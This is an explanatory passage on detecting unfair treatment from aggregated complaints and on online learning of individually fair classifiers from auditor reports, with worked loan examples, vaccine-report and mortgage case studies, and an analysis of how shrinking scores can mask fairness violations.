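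One complaint provides little evidence about individual fairness. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that uses many complaints to look for groups whose members suffer a particular harm more often than average.

### Comparing a group's share of complaints with its size

The organisation that collects the complaints first defines the harm, such as the refusal of a loan to a qualified applicant. People who believe this has happened to them then file a report. The method uses only the characteristics that place them in groups, such as age, sex or neighbourhood, so Ben doesn't have to name anyone the bank treated better. Groups may overlap. The organisation must also know what share of all the bank's applicants belongs to each group. The software flags a group if

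share of reports > β × share of applicants,

where β (beta) is a number above 1 that the organisation chooses.

Suppose 10,000 equally qualified people apply to the bank, 2,000 from Westside and 8,000 from elsewhere. The bank refuses 200 of the Westside applicants (10%) and 400 of the others (5%). If half of the refused applicants in each group complain, 100 complaints come from Westside and 200 from elsewhere. Westside has 20% of the applicants but a third of the complaints, 1.67 times its share of applicants. This ratio equals Westside's *relative risk*, the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate (10% / 6%).

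The two figures match because harmed people complain equally readily everywhere. Dai and colleagues assume less than that. They count the reports per harmed person, including mistaken reports, and assume that this number is at most b times the overall average in any group. They prove that a flagged group then has

relative risk ≥ β / b.

If b is 1.25 and a group has at least 1.75 times its share of the reports, its relative risk is at least 1.4.

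A second formula gives a minimum for the rate of harm itself:

rate of harm ≥ (β − f) / (t − f).

Here t is the rate at which harmed members of the group report, divided by the average reporting rate of all applicants, and f is the same ratio for unharmed members. In the example, 3% of all applicants complain. Half of the harmed Westside applicants complain and none of the unharmed ones do, so t is 16.7 and f is 0. With β at 1.67, the formula gives 10%, which is the true rate. A real organisation would have to guess t and f, because it could not work them out from complaints alone.

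### Testing while complaints arrive

An organisation that waits for a full year of complaints leaves people exposed to the harm in the meantime. But if it repeats an ordinary significance test after every complaint, it will eventually get a false alarm. Dai and colleagues use *sequential tests*, which allow for checking after every complaint.

The test they recommend works like a series of bets. The software starts with an imaginary $1 and bets that the next complaint will come from Westside. With β at 1.2, it tests whether Westside's share of complaints is above 1.2 × 20% = 24%. A complaint from Westside multiplies the money by 1 + 0.76λ, and any other complaint multiplies it by 1 − 0.24λ. The size of the bet, λ, lies between 0 and 1, and the software adjusts it as complaints come in.

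If λ stays at 0.5, the two multipliers are 1.38 and 0.88. When Westside's true share is 24%, they average exactly 1, so the software can make money only by luck. The chance that it ever reaches $100 is then at most 1%, however often anyone checks. If a third of the complaints come from Westside, the money passes $100 after about 210 complaints.

To test many groups, the software bets on each separately and needs a larger sum before it flags one. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm to 10%, it must reach $100 on a group when testing 10 groups and $1,000 when testing 100. In the example, testing 100 groups instead of 10 raises the number of complaints needed only from about 210 to about 310. A group's small size can raise the number much more. If Westside had 2% of the applicants and 3.3% of the complaints, the software would need about 2,800 complaints to reach $100, even with the best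 fixed λ.

### Vaccine reports

Dai and colleagues first replayed real reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. The reports came from VAERS, the US government's database of suspected vaccine side effects. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex, and set β to 2, assuming that unharmed people in any group report at no more than twice the average rate. If so, any group flagged under the second formula includes some real cases.

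The betting test flagged men aged 18–29 on March 23, 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12–17 on May 8, after 241 reports. With β set to 3, it flagged the two groups after 80 and 302 reports, respectively. The studies that identified young men as the most affected group came later.

The researchers knew in advance which side effect to examine, although they argue that doctors' case reports from early 2021 would have pointed to it. Reporting was also less of a problem than it would be for loans. VAERS receives voluntary reports from patients and mandatory ones from manufacturers and health professionals, but nobody would have to report Ben's refusal.

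### Simulated mortgage complaints

The second experiment started from a known racial disparity in US mortgage lending. The Markup's *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data* (2021) found that lenders in 2019 were nearly twice as likely to deny Black applicants as similarly qualified White ones. The journalists analysed more than two million applications, according to Marketplace (2021).

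Dai and colleagues took the data for three of the largest lenders, with about 183,000 applicants in the final dataset, and formed 115 groups by race, sex and age. They defined harm as a refusal despite a healthy ratio of debt to income. No complaints existed, so they simulated three patterns. In one, refused applicants with healthy debt ratios complained 90% of the time and those with the worst ratios 10% of the time. In another, everyone complained, and in the last, those with the worst ratios complained most. The betting test flagged its first group after this many complaints, on average:

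| β | Healthiest complain most | Everyone refused complains | Least healthy complain most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 | 519 | 403 |
| 1.4 | 1,542 | 1,073 | 718 |
| 1.6 | 4,157 | 2,714 | 1,688 |
| 1.8 | 16,425 | 9,977 | 4,629 |

The first group flagged had an average relative risk of 1.65 to 1.98, depending on the setting, so the test usually found groups with a real excess of harm. A simpler test, which counts complaints and has an approximate guarantee, needed only 60 to 85 complaints at the lowest β, but it found groups with somewhat less harm. Dai and colleagues do not name the groups, so readers can't check whether they are the ones The Markup identified.

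The definition of harm also has a weakness, because it counts refused applicants with healthy debt ratios as a share of all the group's applicants rather than of those with healthy ratios. Suppose 80% of one group have healthy ratios and the lender refuses 10% of them, so 8% of the group suffer harm. In another group, 40% have healthy ratios and the lender refuses 15% of them, so 6% of the group suffer harm. The first group has the higher rate of harm, although the lender refuses a larger share of the healthy applicants in the second.

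### When one group complains more readily

The method's main weakness is that people differ in how readily they complain. Here are three banks with the same 10,000 applicants:

| | Refused in Westside | Refused elsewhere | Share of refused who complain | Complaints | Westside's share of complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 200 (10%) | 400 (5%) | Half everywhere | 100 and 200 | 33% |
| Bank B | 120 (6%) | 480 (6%) | Half in Westside, a quarter elsewhere | 60 and 120 | 33% |
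| Bank C | 200 (10%) | 400 (5%) | A quarter in Westside, half elsewhere | 50 and 200 | 20% |

Bank B refuses applicants from every area at the same rate, but its Westside applicants complain twice as readily as the others, so the complaints make Westside look as badly treated as it is at Bank A. Bank C treats Westside as badly as Bank A does, but its Westside applicants complain half as readily as the others, so their share of complaints looks normal.

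Dai and colleagues acknowledge that reporting rates vary and propose raising β to allow for this. At Bank B, there are 0.5 complaints per refused applicant in Westside and 0.3 overall, so b is 1.67. To be sure that a flagged group has a relative risk of at least 1.2, the bank's critics would have to set β at 1.2 × 1.67 = 2. The software would then no longer flag Westside at Bank B, but it would not flag Westside at Bank A either.

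They also recommend starting with a low β and raising it, which is statistically valid even when the same complaints are reused. This shows how much reporting rates would have to differ to explain a pattern away. If the software still flagged Westside with β at 3, Westside's rate of harm could be average or lower only if it had at least three times the average number of complaints per harmed person.

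The mortgage simulation gives some further reassurance. With β at 1.2, a relative risk of 1.2 is guaranteed only if b is 1, but in the three patterns some groups had 1.4, 2.3 and 2.7 times the average number of reports per harmed person. The test still tended to find groups with a high relative risk. However, the simulated applicants' willingness to complain depended only on their debt ratios, so the simulation did not include a group that complains more than others in the same financial position, as happens at Bank B.

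Research on complaints to city governments suggests that such differences can be large. *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (2023) estimates that the reporting rate for floods ranged from about 0.1 to 0.9 across New York census tracts. Areas with a higher proportion of White residents reported more, even after adjusting for five other demographic features. *Scaling the Queue* (2026) cites a finding that higher-income neighbourhoods report more of their problems. If borrowers behave the same way, Bank C may be a more realistic worry than Bank B.

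Cities can partly correct for differences in how readily residents report problems. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) presents a method that estimates reporting rates from how quickly duplicate reports of the same incident arrive, without needing to know the true number of incidents. This method would be hard to apply to refused loans because, unlike a pothole, a refused loan usually has only one person to complain about it.

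### From a pattern to a pair

If the assumption about reporting holds, a flag establishes, with a small chance of a false alarm, that members of a group suffer the defined harm more often than average, but not why. *When Mortgage Data Can't Prove Discriminatory Lending* (2025), an article by the consultancy Cornerstone Research, describes a case in which applicants accused Wells Fargo of discriminating against minorities. In August 2025 the court refused to let them sue as a class because they had shown a disparity in denial rates but had no class-wide evidence that the bank had caused it.

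A flag doesn't prove an individual-fairness violation. Suppose Bank A gives every Westside applicant a score of 0.90 and every other applicant 0.95. Even if all the applicants are at distance 0 from one another, the gap of 0.05 is within a slack of 0.1, so no pair is a violation, although the bank refuses Westside applicants twice as often.

The lack of a flag does not rule out violations either. Another bank might give half the applicants in each neighbourhood a score of 1 and the other half 0.88, depending on the brand of their phone. It would refuse 6% of applicants in each neighbourhood, so no neighbourhood would stand out if people complained equally readily. But with the same slack, every pairing of an applicant who scored 1 with one who scored 0.88 is a violation, which makes 25 million unfair pairs. The software could detect this pattern only if the complaint form asked about phones.

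In Ben's case, a flag on Westside is a reason to investigate. A regulator with access to the bank's records could search for similar applicants who received higher scores and show a panel his file alongside each of theirs.

### Complaint systems in 2026

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a working reporting system needs. People must be able to report their experiences with a specific AI system, and an administrator must combine the reports over time and decide in advance what result will lead to action. In the paper's hypothetical loan example, a nonprofit collects applicants' complaints and uses any pattern it finds to help start a discrimination case.

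A bank that runs its own complaints system knows who applied and can change its policy, but it can also ignore or hide the results. An outside organisation can put pressure on the bank through the press or the courts, but it sees little beyond the complaints and may run out of money. It also needs to know each group's share of applicants. The US government publishes this data for mortgages, after a delay, but for other decisions the organisation may have to get it from the bank.

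The administrator also has to decide how people learn about the system and how to check what they report. A complaint form attached to every decision would reach all applicants, while advertisements might reach only some. Checking a sample of complaints could show how reporting differs between groups. It could also expose organised campaigns of false complaints, which are a serious risk. If a bank refused 6% of applicants everywhere and half of those refused complained, 60 invented complaints would raise Westside's share of complaints from 20% to 33%.

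Dai and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that, to their knowledge, no public system of this kind was in mainstream use for AI. Several existing systems have some of the parts:

- VAERS combines reports and looks for patterns, but it covers vaccines.
- The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each consumer's complaint to the company, which must respond. Academics have found troubling patterns in these complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted.
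- One hospital system collects clinicians' comments on software that writes notes of medical appointments. Researchers have grouped the comments to find recurring errors, but only after the fact.
- FairFare gathers pay data from ride-share drivers. The results have helped drivers organise and have influenced legislation, but the project measures pay rather than collecting complaints of every kind.

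Public databases of AI incidents draw mainly on news stories, which *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) calls the primary record of AI harm. A refusal like Ben's would rarely make the news. Some regulations require incident reports, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) explains that this duty falls on the organisations that develop, provide or deploy AI.

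The EU's AI Act gives individuals a right to complain to a national authority, but a country has to appoint one first. Denmark had not done so by early August 2026, and people there had no national route for complaints, according to the Danish newspaper report *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (B.T., 2026).

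## How does a classifier learn from reports of violations?

A report that Ana's score is too far above Ben's identifies one fault in the bank's policy, but the bank also needs to treat future applicants better. Researchers study this as *online learning*, in which an algorithm called the *learner* updates the policy as new people, outcomes and reports arrive.

### One round

Bechavod gives the example of a government lender that wants to predict repayment accurately and treat similar applicants alike. It periodically hires panels of financial experts, ethicists and others to report assessments they consider unfair. Each round has five steps:

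1. The learner deploys a policy.
2. A group of people arrives, say 20 loan applicants, and the policy gives each of them a score.
3. The auditors examine the files and scores and report a violation if they find one.
4. The outcomes appear, such as who repaid.
5. The learner uses the report and the outcomes to change the policy for the next round.

The mathematical guarantees still hold if the economy changes between rounds, applicants adapt their files to the policy, or the bank replaces its auditors. They hold even if an opponent who knows the policy chooses the applicants, outcomes and auditors.

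Auditors compare only people who arrive in the same round. If Ana applies in March and Ben in June, nobody checks the difference between their scores. Gillen and colleagues defend this limit by arguing that a learner should be able to improve without being bound by decisions it made before it had learned anything about the standard. They add that if comparisons extended across rounds, in some cases no algorithm could keep both its errors and its violations low.

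### Two totals to keep low

The learner's *regret* measures its accuracy:

regret = the learner's total errors − the total errors of the best fixed policy that would have passed the audit in every round.

Fairness is measured by a separate total, the number of rounds with a violation. In Bechavod's version, a round with ten unfair pairs counts the same as a round with one.

Both totals should grow more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so that the average per round shrinks towards zero. If violations grew as the square root of T, for example, there might be 100 in the first 10,000 rounds and 1,000 in the first million. The share of rounds with a violation would fall from 1% to 0.1%.

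Keeping only one of the totals low is easy. A bank can avoid all violations by giving everyone the same score, or keep its errors low by ignoring the auditors and using any standard online learning algorithm. Running the two methods side by side doesn't achieve both aims, because the auditors judge only the policy the bank deploys. While everyone gets the same score, the auditors have nothing to object to, so the algorithm gets no information about their standard.

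Adding the two totals can also fail. Suppose again that Ana would repay and Ben would default, so the expected errors on the two are 1 minus the gap between their scores. The auditors accept a gap of up to 0.2, and the learner incurs a penalty of 0.5 for each unit above that. Widening the gap by 0.1 then reduces expected errors by 0.1 and adds only 0.05 to the penalty, so the learner does best with a gap of 1. It then makes no errors, while the best fair policy makes 0.8 expected errors per round. The learner's regret is therefore −0.8 in every round, which makes the combined total look excellent even though every round contains a violation.

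### What one report reveals

If the auditors object to Ana's 0.8 and Ben's 0.4, the bank knows that a gap of 0.4 is too large and, by the same standard, so is any wider gap. The objection doesn't show whether a gap of 0.3 is acceptable. The bank could find out by trying 0.3 on similar applicants, but that might be another violation.

Bechavod and colleagues point out that asking for the exact size of each violation would let the bank assess every possible policy at once, but people find such questions harder to answer. Without those numbers, the bank may never discover which policies would have passed the audit in every round, even after the last round. It may therefore be impossible to calculate the bank's regret, which is the quantity the guarantees limit.

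A report on Ana and Ben is also of little use for other applicants unless something connects the cases. Gillen and colleagues connect them by assuming a formula for the distance. The later methods connect them through the policy, which has to apply the same rules to all applicants.

### Learning the distance

Gillen and colleagues study a learner that chooses one person in each round, for example to receive a loan, and sees the profit from that person only. An appendix extends the method to any number of people. The expected profit is a weighted sum of the person's features, and the learner doesn't know the weights at first. The auditor's distance is a Mahalanobis distance, whose weights are also unknown to the learner. After each round, the auditor reports every pair whose chances of selection differ by more than the distance between them, however small the excess.

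Under the assumed formula, a report about one pair narrows the possible distances for all pairs. In the simplest case, the distance depends on one unknown weight between 0 and 1, and the learner starts by acting as if the weight were 0.5. If the auditor reports a violation, the true weight must be smaller, which rules out half the range. About 20 such reports would narrow the range to a millionth of its original width.

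However, it can be unprofitable to always assume the middle value. To maximize profit, a learner would assume the largest weight still possible, because it permits the widest gaps. But a report would then rule out only the edge of the range, so the learner could make many similar mistakes before it got close to the true weight.

Gillen and colleagues show that one algorithm can achieve both aims. They first assume the profits are known, in which case finding the best decision under an estimated distance is a linear program. They then extend the method to learn the profits as well. The regret grows roughly as √T, and the number of violations grows only with the logarithm of T.

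That growth is very slow, but it starts from a high level. The number of rounds with a violation larger than ε (epsilon) is at most a constant times

k² · m² · log(m/ε),

where k is the number of people per round and m the number of features. With 20 people and 10 features, k² · m² is already 40,000.

### Turning reports into training examples

The method of Bechavod and colleagues needs at most one reported pair per round. It turns each report into artificial training examples and adds them to the real ones. It assumes no formula for the distance, so the learner does not try to estimate it.

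If the auditor reports Ana and Ben, the software adds several copies of Ana's file with the label "no" and the same number of copies of Ben's with the label "yes". These labels are not predictions that Ana will default and Ben will repay. They only make a wide gap costly. The expected error on a copy of Ana is her score, and the expected error on a copy of Ben is 1 minus his score, so C copies of each add

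C · [1 + score(Ana) − score(Ben)]

to the total error. At scores of 0.8 and 0.4, each pair of copies adds 1.4 errors, and at 0.7 and 0.5 it adds 1.2. An ordinary learning algorithm that knows nothing about fairness will therefore narrow the gap simply by reducing its errors.

The number of copies, C, has to be large enough that the learner never gains from a violation. Bechavod and colleagues set C to at least (k + 1)/ε, where ε is now the difference between the auditor's slack and the slightly stricter slack that the fair comparison policy must meet. In a round with a violation, the learner can make at most k fewer errors than the fair policy, but the copies add at least C · ε more to its loss than to the fair policy's. Since C · ε is at least k + 1, the learner's total loss is at least 1 higher. With 20 applicants and an ε of 0.04, this means 525 copies of each of the two people, or 1,050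 artificial examples next to 20 real ones.

In the 2020 conference version of their paper, Bechavod and colleagues stated that both regret and violations grow roughly as √T. In January 2022 they reported an error in the proof. The bound on regret still holds, but the bound on violations now also requires assuming that, over the rounds without a violation, some policy that is fair in every round does at least as well as the learner.

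This assumption can fail because a policy that is fair to today's 20 applicants may be unfair to tomorrow's. By switching between such policies, the learner could make fewer errors than any single policy that is always fair. This reduction in errors could then offset violations in other rounds. Bechavod and colleagues expect the assumption to hold, at least roughly, when the rounds resemble one another. According to Bechavod's 2024 paper, the approach guarantees a slower rate, T^(7/9), for both totals.

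### From past rounds to new applicants

The guarantees so far cover only people who have already applied. If all applicants come from one unchanging population, Bechavod and colleagues can extend the guarantees to future applicants. They average all the policies the learner has deployed, so a person's score is her average score under those policies.

Averaging policies can spread unfairness across more pairs. Suppose each of 1,000 policies treats 1% of all pairs unfairly, but each a different 1%. In the worst case, the average policy slightly exceeds the limit on every pair that any of the policies treated unfairly, which might be all pairs.

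Bechavod and colleagues avoid this by allowing the average policy a little more slack. The average can exceed the limit on a pair by an extra 0.1 only if at least 100 of the 1,000 policies treat that pair unfairly. The shares of pairs that the policies treat unfairly add up to 1,000 × 1% = 10, so at most 10/100 = 10% of pairs can exceed the limit by that much. Both the extra slack and the share of unfair pairs shrink roughly as 1/T^(1/4), where T is the number of rounds. Ignoring constants, that is 0.1 after 10,000 rounds and 0.03 after a million. This result relies on the same extra assumption as the limit on violations.

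### When the bank never sees some outcomes

A bank finds out whether Ana repays only if it gives her a loan. If it wrongly refuses people like Ben, it gets no repayment records that would reveal the mistakes, so it can't count or correct them. Researchers call this problem *one-sided feedback*.

Bechavod and Roth extend the method to this situation and to panels of auditors. They replace the usual count of errors with a loss that the bank can always calculate:

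| Decision and outcome | Actual error | Substitute loss |
|---|---|---|
| Approve someone who repays | 0 | 0 |
| Approve someone who defaults | 1 | 1 |
| Refuse someone who would have repaid | 1 | 1/2 |
| Refuse someone who would have defaulted | 0 | 1/2 |

Refusing a good borrower instead of approving them raises the actual error by 1 and the substitute loss by 1/2, and so does approving a bad borrower instead of refusing them. The substitute loss therefore halves every difference between two policies without changing which is better.

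The bank still doesn't know what it would have lost by approving someone it refused. The usual remedy is to give more weight to outcomes from people whom the policy seldom approves. If people like Ben have a 40% chance of approval, each outcome the bank sees counts 2.5 times, which on average makes up for the missing ones. This doesn't work if the policy never approves such people, and if it rarely does, the few outcomes available each have a large influence, so learning from one-sided feedback is slower.

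Bechavod and Roth offer two algorithms. In one, regret and violations both grow as T^(4/5), but the computer must store a weight for every possible decision rule. If there are 30 yes-or-no features, and a rule can require "yes", require "no" or ignore each one, there are 3^30, or about 206 trillion, possible rules. The other algorithm avoids storing these weights, but its regret and violations grow as T^(41/45), which is hardly slower than T.

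### Adding a penalty to the loss

Artificial examples increase each round from 20 cases to more than 1,000, and the guarantees get worse as rounds get larger. Bechavod's 2024 method instead adds a penalty directly to the loss and leaves the training cases unchanged.

The method builds on an algorithm called Context-FTPL, short for "follow the perturbed leader". The algorithm trains a yes-or-no classifier on all past data plus some randomly generated examples. Because the random examples differ each time, so do the resulting classifiers. The policy consists of all the classifiers that this process could produce, and a person's score is the probability that such a classifier approves her. One round then works like this:

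1. The software trains many classifiers, each with new random examples. If 80% of them approve Ana and 40% approve Ben, their estimated scores are 0.8 and 0.4.
2. The auditors see the files and the estimated scores, and each gives her objections.
3. The panel's voting rule combines the objections, and the learner receives one violating pair, or a message that there is none.
4. Once the outcomes are known, the software calculates a loss for every possible policy, consisting of the average error plus a penalty based on the reported pair.
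5. The software adds this loss to the record on which it will train the next round's classifiers.

The software uses a sample of classifiers because nobody can calculate the exact scores. Showing the auditors one classifier at a time would mislead them. Suppose half the classifiers approve only Ana and the other half approve only Ben. Both then have a score of 0.5, so the policy treats them identically. But each classifier approves one and refuses the other, a gap of 1, so the auditors would object every time. Bechavod and Roth prove that for some policies with no violation, every sampled classifier would trigger a report.

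Estimated scores are slightly wrong, so Bechavod has the auditors use a smaller slack than the one in the guarantee. Suppose alpha is 0.1 and ε is 0.04. The software trains enough classifiers to bring every estimated score within 0.005 of the true one, with high probability, so an estimated gap is off by at most 0.01. The auditors use a slack of 0.08. If the true gap exceeds their distance by more than 0.1, the estimated gap exceeds it by more than 0.09, and they will report it. The learner competes with policies that would have met a slack of 0.06, which leaves a margin below the auditors' 0.08 as well.

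If the auditors report Ana and Ben, a policy's penalty is

λ · [score(Ana) − score(Ben) − 0.4 + 0.02],

where 0.4 is the gap that the auditors saw, 0.02 is half of ε, and λ (lambda) sets the size of the penalty. A policy that keeps the gap at 0.4 pays 0.02λ. One that narrows it to 0.3 has a penalty of −0.08λ, which counts in its favour. The formula doesn't contain the auditors' distance, so the learner never needs to know it. A policy that meets the slack of 0.06 never pays a penalty, because its gap is always at least 0.02 below the one that the auditors reported. This step of the proof requires the panel to act like a single auditor on each pair, as it does under a monotone rule.

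The value of λ determines the balance between regret and violations. A learner's average error can be lower than the best fair policy's by at most 1 per round, or T in total. If each violation adds a penalty proportional to λ, that advantage can offset about T/λ violations. A larger λ therefore reduces violations, but it also makes the losses larger and harder to learn from, and regret grows as λ · √T. When λ is T^(1/4), both totals grow as T^(3/4). With one-sided labels, Bechavod sets λ at T^(1/6), and both totals grow as T^(5/6).

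### How fast the guarantees improve

The table compares the efficient algorithms. The same rate applies to regret and to violations, and the numbers leave out all constants.

| Outcomes the bank sees | Method | Growth | Total after 1,000,000 rounds | Increase in rounds that halves the average per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | Artificial examples | T^(7/9) | 46,000 | 23 times |
| Everyone's | Penalty | T^(3/4) | 32,000 | 16 times |
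| Approved applicants' only | Artificial examples | T^(41/45) | 293,000 | 2,400 times |
| Approved applicants' only | Penalty | T^(5/6) | 100,000 | 64 times |

The improvement is largest for one-sided labels, which is the realistic case for a bank. Over a million rounds, violations would occur in about 10% of rounds instead of 29%. The slower algorithm with a weight for every rule would lower this to about 6.3%, if a computer could run it.

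A bank that treated each day's applicants as one round would need more than 2,700 years to complete a million rounds. If it treated every 20 applicants as a round, it would need 20 million applicants, and an auditor on a panel that requires complete answers would have to judge 190 million pairs, except those that software can rule out.

The constants make the guarantees much weaker. For the penalty method with full labels, the limit on violations is a constant times

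(1/ε) · s^(3/4) · k^(3/4) · √(log N) · T^(3/4).

Here N is the number of possible decision rules, and s is the size of a *separating set*, a list of example files on which any two rules disagree at least once. If ε is 0.04, 20 people arrive per round, s is 30 and N is 206 trillion, the limit is about 17,000 · T^(3/4). This is more than T until T reaches about 9 × 10^16, so before that point the limit does not rule out a violation in every round.

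These are worst-case limits, and a real learner facing ordinary applicants might do far better. The three papers by Bechavod and his co-authors contain proofs but no experiments, so they leave this untested. For now, the rates are better evidence of which method is preferable in principle than of how many violations a bank should expect.

Computing time is another obstacle. Researchers call these algorithms efficient because they count training a classifier on all the past data as a single step. The earlier methods take T such steps in every round, while Bechavod's method takes a number of steps that depends mainly on 1/ε². At an ε of 0.04 and a 95% chance of success, his formula gives about 820,000 training runs per round when T is a million, only slightly fewer than the earlier methods, and about 1.1 million when T is a billion.

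The algorithms also work only for types of rules with a known small separating set. Bechavod lists several, including decision lists and linear classifiers with rounded weights, but not neural networks.

### Could a better algorithm exist?

Bechavod leaves open how many violations are unavoidable. A constant score causes none, but its regret grows in proportion to T. Any other policy risks a violation, because the learner starts without knowing the auditors' standard. Knowing how far T^(3/4) is from the best possible rate would require a *lower bound*, a proof that no algorithm can do better than a certain rate.

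Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits*, prove such a bound for an easier problem. Their learner already knows the distance when it starts, so it needs no auditor and can satisfy the fairness rule in every round without slack. The rule even covers people who arrive in different rounds. Applicants come from one fixed population, and the learner sees the result of only the option it chooses.

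Even then, fairness slows learning. With m features, where m is 4 or more, regret over T rounds grows as T^((m−2)/(m−1)), compared with √T without the fairness constraint. For 10 features and a million rounds, that is about 215,000 instead of about 1,000. An unconstrained lender only has to learn the few weights that define the line between good and bad risks. A fair lender can't switch abruptly from refusal to approval at that line, so it has to raise the chance of approval gradually. It has to learn a whole surface, because the best slope at each point depends on how many people are nearby.

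This bound concerns only errors, since the learner commits no violations, and it compares the learner with all possible fair policies. Bechavod's learner is compared only with mixtures of a given set of rules, which is an easier target. The bound therefore doesn't answer Bechavod's question, but it does show that a bank would still lose accuracy even if it had the perfect distance.

### Removing violations by shrinking the scores

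All these methods judge unfairness by the gap between two scores, and a bank can narrow every gap without treating anyone differently. Shah demonstrated this in November 2026 with his neural network for predicting reoffending. He moved every score towards 0.5 with the formula

new score = 0.5 + c · (old score − 0.5),

where c is between 0 and 1. If c is 0.1, Ana's 0.8 becomes 0.53 and Ben's 0.4 becomes 0.49. The gap falls from 0.4 to 0.04, well within the limit of 0.2. But if the bank approves everyone above 0.5, Ana still gets the loan and Ben still doesn't.

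Shah compared shrinking with retraining the network under stricter limits. He counted violations in every row by his respondents' median tolerances, 0.039 for one group of defendants and 0.063 for the other:

| Network | Pairs in violation | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.1% | 68.1% | 0.211 |
| Retrained with limits of 0.039 and 0.063 | 3.4% | 67.2% | 0.218 |
| Retrained with a limit of 0.039 for both groups | 1.9% | 66.6% | 0.222 |
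| Original, scores shrunk by half | 2.0% | 68.1% | 0.224 |
| Original, scores shrunk to a tenth | 0.0% | 68.1% | 0.244 |

Shrinking the scores to a tenth of their size removed every observed violation without changing any yes-or-no prediction, so accuracy stayed the same. By these two measures, shrinking looks better than retraining.

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0, so lower is better. If Ana repays and Ben defaults, their original scores give (0.2² + 0.4²)/2 = 0.10, and the shrunken ones give (0.47² + 0.49²)/2 = 0.23. Giving everyone 0.5 would produce 0.25. The Brier score of Shah's original network was 0.039 below 0.25, but after the strongest shrinking it was only 0.006 below. The network's scores still ranked the defendants in the same order, but they had lost most of their value as estimates of risk.

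The trick works only when the score is not the real chance of a favourable decision. If the bank actually drew lots, Ana would have a 53% chance and Ben a 49% chance, so it would treat them nearly equally. But the expected errors on the pair would rise from 0.6 to 0.96. Bechavod's regret counts expected errors, so it would include this increase.

The most direct remedy is therefore to audit people's actual probabilities of approval. Under a cutoff of 0.5, Ana's chance of approval is 1 and Ben's is 0, however close their scores are, and the gap of 1 is a clear violation. Retraining doesn't solve this either, because two close scores can still fall on opposite sides of the cutoff.

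Sometimes the score itself matters, for example when a judge reads it before making a decision. An auditor's tolerance then applies only to the scale on which she gave it. If she accepts a gap of 0.04 between ordinary scores, she might still object to a gap of 0.04 that was 0.4 before the scores were shrunk. The bank should ask her again after any change of scale. It could also check whether about 53% of the people with a shrunken score of 0.53 repay. If the original scores were accurate, about 80% of them would.

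Shah recommends reporting violations alongside a measure such as the Brier score and the largest change to anyone's score. Shrinking scores to a tenth moves Ana's by 0.27, although moving hers and Ben's by 0.1 each would have been enough. The Brier score alone is poor at detecting milder shrinking. With about 2% of pairs in violation, the retrained network had a Brier score of 0.222 and the network with halved scores had one of 0.224, a difference about as large as the variation between runs.
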